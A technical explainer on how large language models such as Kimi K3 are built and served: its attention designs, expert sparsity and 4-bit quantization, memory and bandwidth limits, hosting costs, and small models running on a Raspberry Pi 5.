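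**Sliding windows** limit a layer to the most recent tokens, often a few hundred or a few thousand, so the program can delete older entries from that layer's cache. A few global layers still read all the earlier tokens. In Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, 27 of the 74 sparse models from 2026 use sliding windows in some layers. Amazon's Ergo has three sliding-window layers for every global one, Inkling has five and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has six. Information from beyond the window can reach a new token only through the global layers or in stages, passed forward from layer to layer. A high ratio of sliding-window to global layers therefore saves memory at some risk to precise recall over long texts.

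**Sparse attention** keeps the old entries but reads only some of them. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small component that needs little computation scores all the earlier tokens, and the full calculation covers only the highest-scoring ones. This reduces computation and the amount of data the program reads at each step. It saves little or no space, because a token that scores low now may score high later, so its entry has to be kept. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Meituan's LongCat-2.5 reduce computation further by reusing one layer's selection in other layers.

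**Linear attention** replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. K3 uses a version called Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head keeps a single grid of 128 by 128 numbers instead of a key and value for every token. If all 69 layers have 96 heads, the grids hold 109 million numbers, which would take up about 0.2 GB at two bytes each, regardless of the text's length.

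Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, analyse how each token changes the grid. Written out with the step that adds new information, the rule is:

new grid = (I − βkkᵀ) × Diag(α) × old grid + βkvᵀ

First, Diag(α) fades the old contents, at a separate rate for each row of the grid. Then (I − βkkᵀ) erases some or all of what the grid holds under the new token's key, k, and βkvᵀ writes the new value, v, in its place. The number β sets how strongly the token overwrites. The model calculates α, β, k and v from the token itself, so it can learn what to keep and what to forget. Each token takes the same amount of computation, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas with standard attention it grows with the square of the length.

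K3 retains 24 layers of full attention with latent compression because a grid of fixed size can't hold every detail of a million tokens. Rots gives the order as three Kimi Delta Attention layers followed by one full-attention layer, repeated 23 times, with one more full-attention layer at the end. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which surveys how models mix the two kinds, finds that the most common mix in 2026 has about one full-attention layer in every four. Moonshot AI first tried the method in Kimi Linear, a small experimental model from 2025, where it cut memory use by up to 75 per cent and produced output up to six times faster at a million tokens. One would expect a 75 per cent saving if three out of four layers no longer have a growing cache.

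Other developers have adopted the method, including Upstage in Solar Open 2, Z.ai in GLM-5.3-Flash and Ant Group in Ling 3.0 Flash. Raschka labels 22 of the 74 models from 2026 as hybrids, which mix full attention with layers that need less computation, usually linear attention or the related Mamba design. Developers can also combine these techniques. Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 linear layers, but Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the other 24 layers now use DeepSeek Sparse Attention. This removes the most computationally demanding step left in K3, in which those 24 layers compare each new token with the entire text.

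K3 also applies attention across its layers. In most models, each layer's output is added to a running total with equal weight, so each layer's share of the total shrinks as more layers are added. K3 groups its layers into eight blocks of up to twelve, and each layer can give more weight to some earlier blocks than to others. In Moonshot AI's earlier experiments, a model built this way matched a standard one while using 20 per cent less computation in training. The method does not affect the size of the cache.

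### How sparse a model should be

The main argument for very sparse models comes from experiments that hold training computation fixed, and Moonshot AI attributes K2's design to this kind of analysis. According to the summary in *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), adding experts without changing the amount of computation consistently lowered the validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. DeepSeek V3 has 32 routed experts for each one it selects, K2 has 48 and K3 has 56.

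K3's claimed gain of 2.5 times over K2 also refers to validation loss. According to Neurohive, K3 needs about 2.5 times less training computation to reach the same loss as K2. But Moonshot AI changed the attention, the connections between layers, the data and the training settings at the same time, so the figure can't show how much the extra experts contributed.

Validation loss is also an imperfect guide to reasoning ability. It averages over all the tokens in ordinary text, and predicting many of them depends on remembering a fact or phrase, where a large store of rarely used weights should help most. Solving a mathematics problem may depend more on how much computation the model does at each step. Making a model sparser could therefore improve its predictions more than its reasoning.

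An experiment that Lee and colleagues designed for another purpose bears on this. They removed half the weights inside every expert of three trained models, then adjusted the remaining weights to compensate. Compared with full versions at the same 4-bit precision, the reduced models scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 4.7 points for Kimi K2.5, 7.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 8.9 for its much smaller Qwen3-30B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they lost 3.9, 2.5 and 8.2 points. All three lost more on mathematics, but only Qwen3.5 did so by a wide margin. This is weak evidence about how to design a model, because removing weights from a trained network disrupts it much more than training it with fewer active weights from the start.

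Developers choose very different shares of a model's parameters to activate for each token. In Raschka's list, the share ranges from 2.9 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to 20.8 per cent for JetBrains' Mellum2 Thinking, a 12-billion-parameter model. It depends partly on the model's total size. Every model with a trillion parameters or more activates between 3.0 and 6.3 per cent, and every model under 30 billion activates between 9 and 20.8 per cent.

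The likely reason is that the two groups run on different machines. A company that hosts a trillion-parameter model spreads the weights over many processors and shares the cost among many customers, so storing an extra expert adds little cost per customer, but the company pays for computation on every token. On a laptop or a phone, memory runs out first. Someone with room for 12 billion parameters has little reason to leave 97 per cent of them idle for each token if the processor can handle more.

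A model's size doesn't determine its active share, however. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models all have an active share of 10 per cent, at 30 billion, 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. Other companies have made their models sparser as they grew. Z.ai's active share fell from 9 per cent in GLM-4.5 to 5.4 per cent in GLM-5, and Alibaba's fell from 9.4 per cent in its largest Qwen3 model to 4.3 per cent in Qwen3.5. Because capable models vary so much, there is probably a broad range of workable shares rather than one best value.

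### Why the whole model still has to be in memory

A computer can't load just the experts it needs ahead of time, because the router in each layer makes a new selection for every token, and only when the token reaches that layer. A server also handles many tokens at once, and the router selects different experts for them. If each expert is equally likely to be selected and the selections are independent, 64 tokens will use about 68 per cent of the experts in a K3 layer, and 256 tokens will use about 99 per cent.

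Lee and colleagues illustrate how much storage this design requires with Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. The published file takes up 595 GB, although those 32 billion parameters would fit in about 19 GB at the same precision.

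## Fewer bits per weight, and the hardware each size needs

At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K2.5 would be about 2,000 GB. Its published file is less than a third that size because Moonshot AI stores the experts' weights in 4 bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the weights lose some precision. How much accuracy the model loses depends on the format and on how the developer prepares the model for the lower precision.

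### How a block of weights becomes 4-bit numbers

Most 4-bit formats follow the same steps:

1. The program divides a grid of weights into short blocks.
2. It finds the largest weight in each block, ignoring signs, and chooses a scale that brings this weight within the range of the format.
3. It divides every weight in the block by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest value that the format allows.
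4. It stores the rounded values and the scale. To use a weight later, it multiplies the rounded value by the scale.

K3 uses MXFP4, a format in which each block contains 32 weights and each scale is a power of two. *Tied Trit-Planes*, a paper on running models from disk, gives the size of a block as 17 bytes. *Tied Trit-Planes* (2026) also lists the values that a weight can take once it has been doubled to remove the fractions. Halving them again gives 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The size follows from the design:

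32 weights × 4 bits + 8 bits for the scale = 136 bits = 17 bytes

136 bits ÷ 32 weights = 4.25 bits per weight

The table below shows the rounding for six weights. The largest in magnitude is −0.52, and 0.125 is the smallest power of two that it can be divided by to give a result between −6 and 6.

| Weight | Divided by 0.125 | Rounded | Multiplied by 0.125 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.40 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
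| −0.07 | −0.56 | −0.5 | −0.0625 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| −0.52 | −4.16 | −4 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.21 | 1.68 | 1.5 | 0.1875 | 0.0225 |

A single large weight can make the other weights in its block less accurate. If this block also contained a weight of 3.0, the scale would have to rise to 0.5, and −0.07, 0.12 and 0.02 would all round to zero. With smaller blocks, a large weight affects fewer others, but more scales are needed. With 16 weights per block, the same 8-bit scale would bring the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

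### Rounding a finished model, or training it to be rounded

The way to quantize a model that takes the least computing is to round its weights after training, which anyone who has downloaded them can do. The result depends heavily on the method. *KBBQ* (2026) tests a transform that prepares the numbers before rounding, on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with plain rounding, the transform raised average scores by 0.5 to 7.1 points, depending on the model and the 4-bit format. These tests also rounded the model's intermediate results to 4 bits, which reduces accuracy more than rounding the weights alone.

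A developer can instead train the model to tolerate rounding. *AllotNet* (2026) describes the usual procedure and applies it to a model of moral judgement with only 23,550 parameters. The training program keeps a precise copy of the weights. At each step it runs the model with rounded weights, measures the error, and corrects the precise copy. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the calculated correction would be zero if the program took rounding into account. The program therefore ignores rounding when it calculates the corrections. Over many steps, the model settles on weights that still work well after rounding.

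Moonshot AI used this kind of training for Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, with INT4, a 4-bit format with evenly spaced values. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company reported that INT4 roughly doubled the model's speed. For K3, this training began when the model started learning from example answers, after the long initial training on text. *Kimi K3* gives the formats as MXFP4 for the weights and MXFP8, an 8-bit format, for the intermediate results. Outsiders can't easily measure how much accuracy K3 lost to quantization, because Moonshot AI published only the quantized weights.

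### Accuracy at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Models lose little, if any, accuracy at eight bits per weight. *KOSMOS* (2026), a paper on software for training large models, cites research in which models trained in MXFP8, an 8-bit format, were as accurate as models trained in a 16-bit format.

Models usually lose little accuracy at 4 bits. Lee and colleagues converted the experts of three models to NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format, and also rounded the experts' inputs. Averaged over six tests, Kimi K2.5 kept 99.4 per cent of its accuracy, Qwen3-30B 98.8 per cent and the largest Qwen3.5 98.4 per cent. The largest Qwen3.5 fell further on school mathematics problems, from 85.1 to 78.9 per cent. K2.5's figure is hard to compare with the others because its published experts were already in a 4-bit format and presumably lost some accuracy before the test.

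The previous section described versions of these models with half of each expert's weights removed. They need between 2.5 and 3 bits per original weight and give some idea of what happens at lower precision. With the paper's own method, they kept 96.1, 89.3 and 93.7 per cent of the original accuracy, in the same order. With an older method that produces files of the same kind, Qwen3.5's score on the mathematics problems fell from 85.1 to 4.6 per cent. Bits per weight are therefore a poor guide to a file's quality unless one also knows the method used to make it.

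Most evidence on K3 itself below 4 bits comes from the people who publish the smaller versions. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* reports the typical error in the weights, relative to their size, as 0.04 at 4 bits, 0.18 at 3 bits and 0.45 at 2 bits. These errors are measured against K3's published weights, so the 4-bit figure is lower than it would be against a 16-bit original. Errors in many weights can partly cancel out, so an error of 0.45 does not mean that the model gets 45 per cent of its answers wrong. QuantTrio ran no formal accuracy benchmark on its version, which uses 2 bits for most of the experts and 3 or 4 for the rest.

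Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, offers a 594 GB "1-bit" version of Kimi K3. It averages 1.7 bits per weight because some parts keep higher precision. Unsloth's guide gives this version a top-1 accuracy of about 78.9 per cent. In such comparisons, the term usually means the share of tokens for which the compressed model's first choice matches the full model's. If that is the meaning here, the two disagree on about one token in five. Many of those disagreements would be harmless choices between similar words, but in a long calculation or a program, each could introduce a mistake.

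On Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF* page, one user compared versions of K3 by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The full model scored 1.35 on 12 short Wikipedia passages, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 74 per cent on average. That is so high that K3 has probably memorised much of the text, so the test is a poor guide to how compression affects reasoning.

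### Why Kimi K3 is a 1.56 TB download

If all of K3's weights were in MXFP4, they would take up:

2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = 1.49 trillion bytes, or 1.49 TB

A copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face takes up 1.56 TB, in 96 weight files of mostly about 17 GB each. Downloading them at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. The copy is larger than it would be if every weight were quantized, because Moonshot AI left some parts of the model unquantized, as the configuration file shows. *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, lists these parts as the attention layers, shared experts, dense layer, output layer and vision components.

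We can check this using the parameter counts in the previous section. The routed experts' 2,723 billion parameters take up 1,447 GB at 4.25 bits each, and the other 55 billion take up 110 GB at 16 bits each. The total, 1,557 GB, is within 0.3 per cent of the 1,561 GB that the cloud company Hyperstack measured.

Converting K3 to another 4-bit format therefore saves nothing. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, the owner of a hardware guide claimed that a 4-bit version would run on eight H100s, Nvidia processors with 80 GB of memory each. Another user replied that K3 was already in 4 bits, and that the eight processors' 640 GB could not hold a file of over 1,500 GB. The owner then corrected the error.

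A second conversion can also reduce accuracy. *KOSMOS* warns that rounding already rounded numbers compounds the error, and recommends starting from the more precise originals. K3 users don't have those originals. They can store the 4-bit values exactly in a format with more bits per value, but the extra bits add no information. AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF* mentions an 8-bit version of about 3 TB, nearly twice the size of the model it came from.

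Earlier models could be shrunk by a larger percentage. Unsloth's guide to Moonshot AI's original K2 describes a reduction of about 80 per cent, from 1,090 GB to 245 GB, at 1.8 bits. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* describes a file of almost the same size, 240 GB, but the saving is only 60 per cent because the published model was 600 GB.

### The two limits: memory and bandwidth

A machine first needs enough memory for the weights, the key-value cache and some working space. K3's configuration specifies a compressed row of 512 numbers per token, so K3's cache is close to the last design in the previous section's cache table. A conversation of the maximum length, a million tokens, would need about 26 GB for its cache, or less if the cache is also quantized. This is small compared with the weights, but a server may have dozens of conversations open at once.

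Memory bandwidth limits how fast a machine can write. To generate a token for one user, the processor has to read every active weight from memory once. It can't reuse the weights for the next token until it has chosen the current one, and they are far too large to keep inside the processor itself. This gives an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

When K3 serves a single user, the processors read about 136 GB per token. The 16 selected experts in each layer account for 26 GB, and the unquantized parts, which run for every token, account for the other 110 GB. These unquantized parts contain only 2 per cent of the model's parameters but account for about 80 per cent of the data read. Multiplying K3's 104 billion active parameters by 4.25 bits gives only 55 GB because it treats the unquantized parts as if they were quantized.

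Actual speeds are lower than the limit because the processors also have to exchange data and start thousands of small calculations. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, generates 118 tokens per second for one user on 16 Nvidia GB300 processors, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). vLLM's developers cut delays by about 10 per cent when there were few users by rewriting the routine for certain multiplications.

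They got a much larger gain from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass, so each reading of the weights can produce more than one token. vLLM reports that this raised the speed to 370 tokens per second with no loss of accuracy. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted an average of 4.73 tokens per pass in coding and 2.61 in creative writing.

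### Why hosting many users is cheaper per token

A server with many users can read a weight once and apply it to all their tokens. For the parts of K3 that always run, this avoids almost all the repeated reading, since one 110 GB read covers every user. The saving is smaller for the routed experts, because different tokens need different experts. The table below assumes, as the previous section did, that each expert is equally likely to be selected.

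| Users writing at once | Share of routed experts needed | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 136 GB | 136 GB |
| 64 | 68% | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 99% | 1,540 GB | 6 GB |

With 64 users, the server reads an eighth as much per token as it does with one user, but it reads eight times as much at each step, so each user's answer arrives more slowly. Beyond 256 users, the server already reads almost the whole model at every step, so extra users add little reading except for their own caches. Eventually, arithmetic or cache space becomes the limit.

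QuantTrio measured this trade-off with its 2.5-bit version of K3 on eight Nvidia H200 processors. A single user received 57 tokens per second. With 64 users, the server produced 800 to 900 tokens per second in total, or about 13 per user.

The same reasoning explains why Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators (processors built for AI) when far fewer can hold the weights. The routed experts take up about 181 GB on each accelerator when spread over eight, but about 23 GB when spread over 64, which leaves much more room for users' caches. The accelerators then have to exchange more data, so Moonshot AI advises linking them all with fast connections. Large installations may also use separate machines for prefill and decode. One arrangement in vLLM's recipe for *Kimi K3* sets aside 2.4 TB of ordinary memory on the prefill machine for caches that users may need again.

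### The smallest machines for four sizes of model

The table gives the approximate size of each model's weights and its maximum speed for one user with 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth. With 400 GB/s, the maximum would be four times as high. The figures for K2.6 apply if only its routed experts are in 4 bits. The figures for the two smaller models are based on 4.25 bits for every weight, so their sizes are slightly too low and their maximum speeds slightly too high.

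| Model | Total / active | Weights | Machine that can hold it | Read per token | Limit per 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 1,561 GB | eight 288 GB accelerators | 136 GB | 0.7 tokens/s |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1T / 32B | about 600 GB | eight H200s or four B300s | 34 GB | 3 tokens/s |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117B / 5.1B | 62 GB | one 80 GB accelerator or a DGX Spark | 2.7 GB | 37 tokens/s |
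| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35B / 3B | 19 GB | a 24 GB graphics card or a 32 GB laptop | 1.6 GB | 63 tokens/s |

**Kimi K3.** According to the cloud company Spheron, eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators have 2,304 GB of memory in total, which leaves about 743 GB after loading the weights. Eight B200s, with 192 GB each, have 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little to hold the weights, so vLLM requires at least 16. vLLM also supports eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators, and its recipe links to a version for Huawei's Ascend processors. Dell's page for *Kimi K3* lists a server that customers can buy to run it, the XE9780 with B300s.

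Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) wrongly claims that K3 can't realistically run on any eight-processor server, because it assumes that no processor has more than 200 GB of memory. Its more cautious conclusion, that serious use needs several servers, agrees with vLLM's advice. Nvidia's recipes for *Kimi K3* use 16 to 32 accelerators.

Older GPUs also work, but more of them are needed. vLLM lists the H200 as verified in its recipe's data file for *Kimi K3* and suggests using two H200 servers. Hyperstack runs the model on 32 H100s in four servers, although the H100 is not on vLLM's list. QuantTrio's 2.5-bit version takes up 899 GiB (965 GB) and fits on one server with eight H200s. Unsloth ran its 1-bit version on four B200s at 36 tokens per second, according to a post on its Hugging Face page.

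**Kimi K2.6.** vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s or four B300s as tested setups and gives a minimum of roughly 640 GB of total memory. Unsloth lists 610 GB for the weights alone, so a machine with the minimum memory would have room for only a few short conversations.

OpenAI published **GPT-OSS 120B** in MXFP4, as SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* notes, so users don't have to quantize it themselves. It fits comfortably in the 128 GB of memory on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer.

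A 24 GB card holds **Qwen3.6 35B-A3B** at 4 bits with about 5 GB to spare. The model uses sparse routing, so the computer reads only some of its weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is smaller but dense, so the computer has to read all 14 GB of its weights for each token, which limits its maximum speed to about a ninth of the sparse model's on the same machine.

All these figures are for running a model, and training one takes considerably more memory.

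### Keeping the experts in ordinary memory or on disk

A desktop computer can have far more ordinary memory than its graphics card has, but ordinary memory is slower. Mixture-of-experts models can use both. The parts that run for every token stay on the card, and the routed experts, only a few of which are used for each token, stay in ordinary memory.

Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* applies this to a trillion-parameter model at 1.8 bits per weight. Unsloth estimates a speed of about 1 to 2 tokens per second with one 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB of ordinary memory. Its estimates are rough, since its earlier guide to the original K2 gave about 5 tokens per second on the same hardware. At 1.5 tokens per second, a thousand-token answer takes about 11 minutes, and many recent models write several thousand tokens of reasoning first.

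A post on Unsloth's page claims that K2.6 at 2 bits generates more than 40 tokens per second on machines with 350 GB of memory. This can't be true of every such machine. Even at 2 bits, the machine has to read roughly 18 GB per token, so 40 tokens per second would require over 700 GB/s, several times the memory bandwidth of an ordinary desktop. The claim may well be right for a machine with several graphics cards.

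K3 is harder to split this way because the parts that always run need 110 GB at their published precision, far more than a consumer card has. Unsloth's smallest complete version exceeds the 512 GB of memory in some well-equipped workstations. The user who published the perplexity comparison offers a version just under 512 GiB that, unlike Unsloth's, removes some experts as well as quantizing the rest.

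If the experts don't all fit in memory, a program can read them from disk as needed. K3 uses 26 GB of routed experts per token, so a drive that reads 7 GB per second would take nearly four seconds per token, or about an hour for a thousand tokens. Keeping frequently used experts in memory would shorten this somewhat. Unsloth expects K2 Thinking to produce less than one token per second when running from disk.

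The cost of running large models this way depends heavily on memory prices, because memory accounts for most of the extra cost. If ordinary memory rose from $4 to $12 per gigabyte, 384 GB would cost about $4,600 instead of about $1,500. The same rise would add only about $260 to the cost of a laptop with 32 GB, which is enough for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B.

### Owning, renting and paying per token

Suppose a software team uses K3 as a coding assistant. In a month it sends 2 billion tokens, 90 per cent of them repeated from earlier requests, and receives 100 million tokens in reply. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 per million that are still in its cache, and $15 per million output tokens. It reports that over 90 per cent of input in coding comes from the cache, so the assumption is realistic. The monthly bill would be:

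200 × $3 + 1,800 × $0.30 + 100 × $15 = $2,640

Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for the 32 H100s that run K3. Prices for buying hardware are less certain because they come from users in a discussion on Moonshot AI's page. One suggested $1 million to $1.5 million for a suitable cluster, and another put 16 DGX Sparks with their networking at about $100,000. The table spreads purchase prices over four years and leaves out electricity, space and staff.

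| Way of running K3 | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's hosted service | $2,640 |
| 32 rented H100s, day and night | $46,720 |
| A cluster bought for $1 million | $20,800 |
| 16 DGX Sparks bought for $100,000 | $2,100 |

The rented cluster would match the hosted price only if the team had about 18 times as much work, which would mean generating an average of 670 tokens per second, day and night. QuantTrio's figures suggest that hardware on this scale could do so, but few organisations have such steady demand. A hosting company can come much closer to steady demand by serving many customers whose busy periods differ.

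The DGX Sparks look competitive, but to handle this workload they would need to generate 38 tokens per second continuously while reading 200 million new tokens a month. The user who recommended them said that he and others had tested clusters of 16 but had not yet run K3 on one.

Smaller models are much cheaper to use through a hosted service. Artificial Analysis lists $1.54 for K3.1 Pro and about $0.09 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, apparently per million tokens of a typical mixture. A team that can use the smaller model would pay about a seventeenth as much. Cost alone therefore rarely justifies running a large model oneself. Better reasons are to keep data confidential, to modify the weights, or to ensure that the model stays available and unchanged.

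Five hours on Hyperstack's cluster cost $320, so a small research group or a determined individual can occasionally run the full K3 without involving Moonshot AI. They still depend on a cloud company, which can refuse a customer or close an account. Running K3 without a cloud company takes a server that costs roughly as much as a house and someone who can maintain it, which limits this option to companies, governments and well-funded laboratories.

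A university department could afford the hardware to run a model with a trillion parameters. Eight H100s would cost $200,000 to $240,000 at the list price one user quoted, and eight DGX Sparks would cost about $50,000 at the price quoted for 16. An individual who accepts slow answers can run a heavily compressed version on a workstation. GPT-OSS 120B needs only one DGX Spark, which costs about $6,000, and a model like Qwen3.6 35B-A3B runs on a computer that many programmers and video-game players already own.

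## How a language model runs on a Raspberry Pi

A Raspberry Pi is a computer on a single circuit board, about the size of a bank card. The British company of the same name sells it to schools, hobbyists and manufacturers. The version with the most memory, 16 GB, can run models with up to a few billion parameters at a useful speed, and a few larger ones slowly. It could hold about 1 per cent of Kimi K3's weights.

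### The board and what it costs

The current model, the Pi 5, has four Arm Cortex-A76 processor cores that run at 2.4 GHz. Raspberry Pi lists versions with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 GB of memory. The cores share a cache of only 2 MB, so a language model's speed depends heavily on main memory. Platform Fools (2026), a hardware blog, calculates the memory's maximum bandwidth from its two 16-bit channels and 4,267 million transfers per second:

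2 × 16 bits × 4,267 million ÷ 8 = 17.1 GB/s

An older laptop has about three times as much.

The Pi used to be very cheap, but the price of its memory chips rose sevenfold in the year to April 2026. The 16 GB version cost $120 when it came out in January 2025, according to TechRadar's *Raspberry Pi 5 price hike*. *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products* (Upton, 2026) put it at $385 from 2 November. The 8 GB version costs $175, according to the TechRadar article, and the 2 GB and 1 GB versions cost $77.50 and $45, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortages drive Raspberry Pi prices up by up to 23%*. The 4 GB version cost $85 in February (OMG! Ubuntu, 2026), and Raspberry Pi raised its price by $25 in April.

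| Memory | Price | A model that fits, with the memory it used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | $45 | Gemma 3 270M (0.7 GB) |
| 2 GB | $77.50 | Gemma 4 E2B in Google's software (1.4 GB) |
| 4 GB | $110 | Qwen2.5 3B (3.0 GB) |
| 8 GB | $175 | Llama 3.2 3B (4.7 GB) |
| 16 GB | $385 | Qwen3 30B-A3B, heavily compressed (10 GB) |

The operating system needs some of this memory too, so the 1 GB and 2 GB boards would have little to spare.

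The board uses little electricity. The hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling measured 2.3 watts at idle on a module with the same processor (Geerling, in *Raspberry Pi CM5 is 2-3x faster, drop-in upgrade (mostly)*). Running a language model raises the draw to a little over 10 watts.

### What the accelerator boards add

Raspberry Pi sells add-on boards with AI accelerators. The first, the AI HAT+, speeds up image recognition but is unsuitable for language models. The AI HAT+ 2 came out in January 2026 with a Hailo-10H chip and 8 GB of its own memory. It cost $130 at launch. By July the price was $200, according to Raspberry Pi's product brief (2026).

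CNX Software (2026) found that the accelerator generated text more slowly than the Pi's own processor with all five models it tried, even though the accelerator's listed speed is much higher. The brief lists 40 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the accelerator, while the Pi's processor manages about 2 trillion 8-bit ones. A distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters ran at 9.0 tokens per second on the processor and 6.7 on the accelerator. Llama 3.2 3B ran at 4.8 on the processor and 2.6 on the accelerator. The accelerator's figures may include the time it took to read the prompt, which would make them slightly too low. Geerling (2026), in *Raspberry Pi's new AI HAT adds 8GB of RAM for local LLMs*, also found the processor faster, but Tom's Hardware rates the accelerator slightly ahead.

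Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, told CNX Software that memory bandwidth limits both the accelerator and the Pi's processor, and that the two have similar memory. Geerling also points to power, because the accelerator can draw at most 3 watts and the Pi's processor about 10. In CNX Software's test, the whole system drew about 7.4 watts with the accelerator and 10.4 without it. Dividing power by speed gives roughly 1.1 joules per token in both cases, so the accelerator doesn't save much energy per answer.

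Upton gives two reasons to buy the accelerator: it should start answering sooner, and it leaves the Pi's processor and memory free for other work, which could suit a robot that has to steer while it talks. An 8 GB Pi with the accelerator costs $375. For $10 more, someone who only wants to run a language model could buy a 16 GB Pi, which can hold larger models and probably run them faster.

### How developers make a small model capable

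**Distillation** gives a small model more to learn from in each piece of text. In ordinary training, the model sees which token actually came next. In one form of distillation, it sees the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gave to every possible next token. After "The cat slept on the", the teacher might give 60 per cent to "sofa", 30 per cent to "bed" and 10 per cent to "roof". The original text contains only one of these, so the teacher's probabilities also tell the small model which other words would have been reasonable. Training then minimises:

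loss = −(0.6 × log q₁ + 0.3 × log q₂ + 0.1 × log q₃)

Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the small model's own probabilities for the three words. The loss is lowest when they match the teacher's.

DeepSeek used the simpler form of distillation, training on the teacher's written answers, to turn existing Qwen and Llama models into small reasoning models. This method can pass on the teacher's manner of reasoning without all of its knowledge. CNX Software asked the 1.5-billion-parameter version to translate "The cat is on the table" into French. In its long reasoning, the model first gave "chien" (dog) as the French for "cat". After 476 tokens it produced "La chat est sur le tablier", which uses the wrong article for "chat" and the word for "apron" instead of "table". Two ordinary Qwen models of the same size gave the correct sentence in eight tokens. One sentence is a tiny test, but it shows that extra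 reasoning can't supply a word the model hasn't learned.

**Longer training** is the second method. A common rule of thumb, from research at DeepMind in 2022, is that a fixed amount of training computation gives the best result with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Small models go far beyond this. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T has 2 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens, as its name indicates, or 2,000 per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the same computation could have trained a model with 20 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens:

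6 × 2 billion × 4 trillion = 6 × 20 billion × 400 billion

By the rule of thumb, the larger model would have been better, but it would need ten times as much memory at the same precision and generate text about a tenth as fast. The developer trains the model only once, while its size affects memory use and speed every time a user runs it.

**Embeddings can stay outside working memory** in Gemma 4 E2B. The "E" stands for "effective", because the program needs roughly 2 billion parameters in working memory, though the model has many more. Most models have one table of embeddings, used at the start, but Gemma 4 E2B also has embeddings for each layer. The program only needs the current token's rows, so the tables can stay in a file on the memory card or disk, and the operating system loads the parts that the program requests. Some of the large 2026 models have lookup tables that work similarly.

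**Hybrid layers** shrink the key-value cache in small models, as they do in Kimi K3, and the saving matters a great deal on a machine with 4 or 8 GB of memory. A model with 24 layers and 32 key-value heads of 64 numbers each, at two bytes per number, needs a 1.6 GB cache for a text of 8,192 tokens. If 18 of the 24 layers keep only a small fixed amount of information, the cache shrinks to about 0.4 GB. Liquid AI's LFM2 family, for example, uses short convolutions in most layers. A short convolution combines each token with the few before it, so the program can discard that layer's data for earlier tokens.

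**Storing each weight in one or two bits** is the most drastic way to save space. In BitNet b1.58, each weight in the main layers is −1, 0 or 1. One of three values takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, hence the name. Multiplying a number by such a weight means adding it, subtracting it or skipping it. Microsoft trained the model with these values from the start instead of rounding the weights afterwards.

BitNet's 2 billion weights would take up 0.4 GB if all were stored at 1.58 bits, but the file in one set of tests was 1.2 GB, so parts of the model must have much higher precision. BitNet still used only 1.5 GB of memory and generated 8.1 tokens per second, while IBM's Granite 3.1 2B, a 4-bit model of similar size, used 3.7 GB and generated 5.8. The testers, who develop the network security program Stratosphere Linux IPS, decided against BitNet for now because few models of its kind exist and they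 saw no clear way to fine-tune it (Stratosphere Linux IPS's *Research and analysis of performance of LLM on the Raspberry Pi 5*).

### Gemma 4 E2B on a Pi 5

Raspberry Pi published measurements of Gemma 4 E2B running in LiteRT-LM, Google's software for language models on small devices. The test used an 8 GB Pi 5 with four threads, one per core, a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer. The Pi processed the prompt at 99 tokens per second (prefill) and generated the answer at 9 tokens per second (decode). Memory use peaked at 1,432 MB.

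Prefill is 11 times faster than decode because the program can fetch each weight once and apply it to many prompt tokens. With 2 billion weights and two operations per weight, prefill at 99 tokens per second takes about 400 billion operations per second, a fifth of the processor's 8-bit maximum. Decode uses less than 2 per cent of that maximum, so the cores spend most of decode waiting for weights.

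The bandwidth rule from the previous section sets the maximum writing speed, but the result depends on how much data the program reads for each token. The model's file is 2,468 MB. If the program read all of it every time, the maximum would be:

17.1 GB/s ÷ 2.468 GB = 6.9 tokens per second

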